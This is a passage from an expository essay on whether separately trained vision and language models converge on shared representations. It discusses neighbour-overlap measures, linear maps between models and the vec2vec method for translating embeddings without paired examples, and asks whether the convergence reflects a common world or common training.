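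Herbst and colleagues also report that, with good captions, separately trained vision and language models shared just over 30% of their neighbours. That is more than the two halves of CLIP shared, though CLIP was trained specifically to match images with text. For comparison, models of the same kind shared about 50%. These comparisons again used 1,024 items, so they support the trend in coarse agreement but don't address the result about fine distinctions.

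The similarity measure is also disputed. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between performance and similarity appears only when similarity is measured by shared neighbours. Two sets of latents can also match despite a low score. If Bob multiplies one of Alice's two latents by 100, each pair is still a function of the other, but his neighbours depend almost entirely on the scaled latent. Similarly, a vision model that gives most weight to an object's pose and a language model that gives most weight to its make could each contain both latents.

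Direct attempts at translation would be better evidence. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work in which one linear map from a vision model to a language model was enough to describe images well. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that no linear map can preserve all the concepts. A linear map would have to preserve relations such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". On 15,455 such analogies, every text model had the right answer among its top ten candidates more than 75% of the time, and every vision model less than 45% of the time.

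They attribute the gap to the data. In one example, two captions about a small bird on a branch have a similarity of 0.97, but the photographs have a similarity of −0.06. Such differences were typically about three times as large between vision and text models as between models of the same kind, and they were only slightly smaller between CLIP's two halves. The argument rules out an exact linear map, but not a useful approximate one or a nonlinear one. They got more telling evidence by joining a vision model to a language model and leaving one concept out of the paired training examples. The combined system failed to recognize the concept, although each model had learned it separately. Evidently the models' representations had not converged closely enough for the other pairs to determine how the missing concept should be mapped.

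### Translation without pairs

In all these comparisons, somebody had already matched each image with its caption. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that uses no matched pairs. It receives one set of embeddings from Alice's text model and another from Bob's, computed from different passages, and has to learn what Bob's model would have produced for each of Alice's passages.

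The two sets give only two separate distributions, so the method has to find the coupling as well as the translation. In general this is impossible, as it was for the two coins in separate rooms, but unequal probabilities give clues. If Alice's passages fall into three clusters containing 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of them, and Bob's clusters have the same proportions, the obvious guess is that clusters of the same size have the same topic. This guess still assumes that both sets sample the same mixture of topics and that the right translation keeps clusters together.

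vec2vec makes assumptions of this kind through its training goals. Translated embeddings must be indistinguishable, to another network, from Bob's real ones. Translating an embedding into Bob's space and back must return the original, and similarities between passages must survive translation. The researchers trained it on passages from Wikipedia answers and user questions, then tested it on held-out passages that both models had processed. The table shows how often the translated embedding was closer to the correct one than to any other candidate. For the test on questions and answers there were 8,192 candidates. The last column gives the result on the same test without any translation.

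| Translation | Questions and answers | Tweets | Medical records | No translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% | 0% |
| GTE to Granite | 95% | 94% | 9% | 0% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% | 0% |

GTE and Stella, the pair in the first row, are both built on an older model called BERT. This probably left them with nearly the same coordinates and little to translate, so their result is not evidence that independent models converge. The other rows are stronger evidence, because those models have different foundations and their embeddings were useless without translation. However, training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues used the best of several attempts for each pair. The poor results on medical records also suggest that the translation is reliable mainly for the kind of text it was trained on.

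They call their result evidence for a strong version of the Platonic hypothesis, limited to networks with the same kind of data and the same training objective. Within those limits the evidence is strong, since the method found the correct coupling without being given it, as the test confirmed. The result depends on the embeddings having an irregular shape, though. If Alice and Bob both trained perfect LeJEPA encoders in a Gaussian world, each set of outputs would form the same round cloud. Every rotation would fit equally well, so the right one would be impossible to find without pairs, even though the Gaussian assumption is what made the latents recoverable up to rotation.

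### A common world or common training

Networks might agree because they have all learned the structure of the same world, or because their makers used similar data, designs and training methods. The results above give some support to both explanations.

Shuffling the captions among the images largely removes the agreement between vision and language models, so similar design alone cannot explain it. Something common to the image and its caption must produce the agreement, and the obvious candidate is the scene they both describe. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) adds that the similarities these models share reflect subtle distinctions in human judgments.

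But a person chose each scene, photographed it and described what seemed important. Language models also learn from text written by people with the same senses and interests. The shared broad categories could therefore reflect how people divide up the world, and a network trained only on data from radar or chemical sensors might divide it differently. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit existing hardware, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

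A network's design also affects how similar it becomes to others. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes networks, built on different fixed vision models, that learned to predict the results of actions in five simulated control tasks. Those built on transformers became more alike during training. One built on a ResNet, an older design that scans an image with small filters, diverged from them even though it trained on the same simulated tasks.

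A cleaner test would vary one factor at a time, for example by training networks of very different designs on recordings that nobody had selected or described. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between networks cannot show what a representation stands for. Suppose a unit in Alice's network and one in Bob's both respond to horses and to cows seen at dusk. The units match perfectly, but that doesn't show whether they stand for "horse" and make the same mistake, or stand for "horse or cow at dusk".
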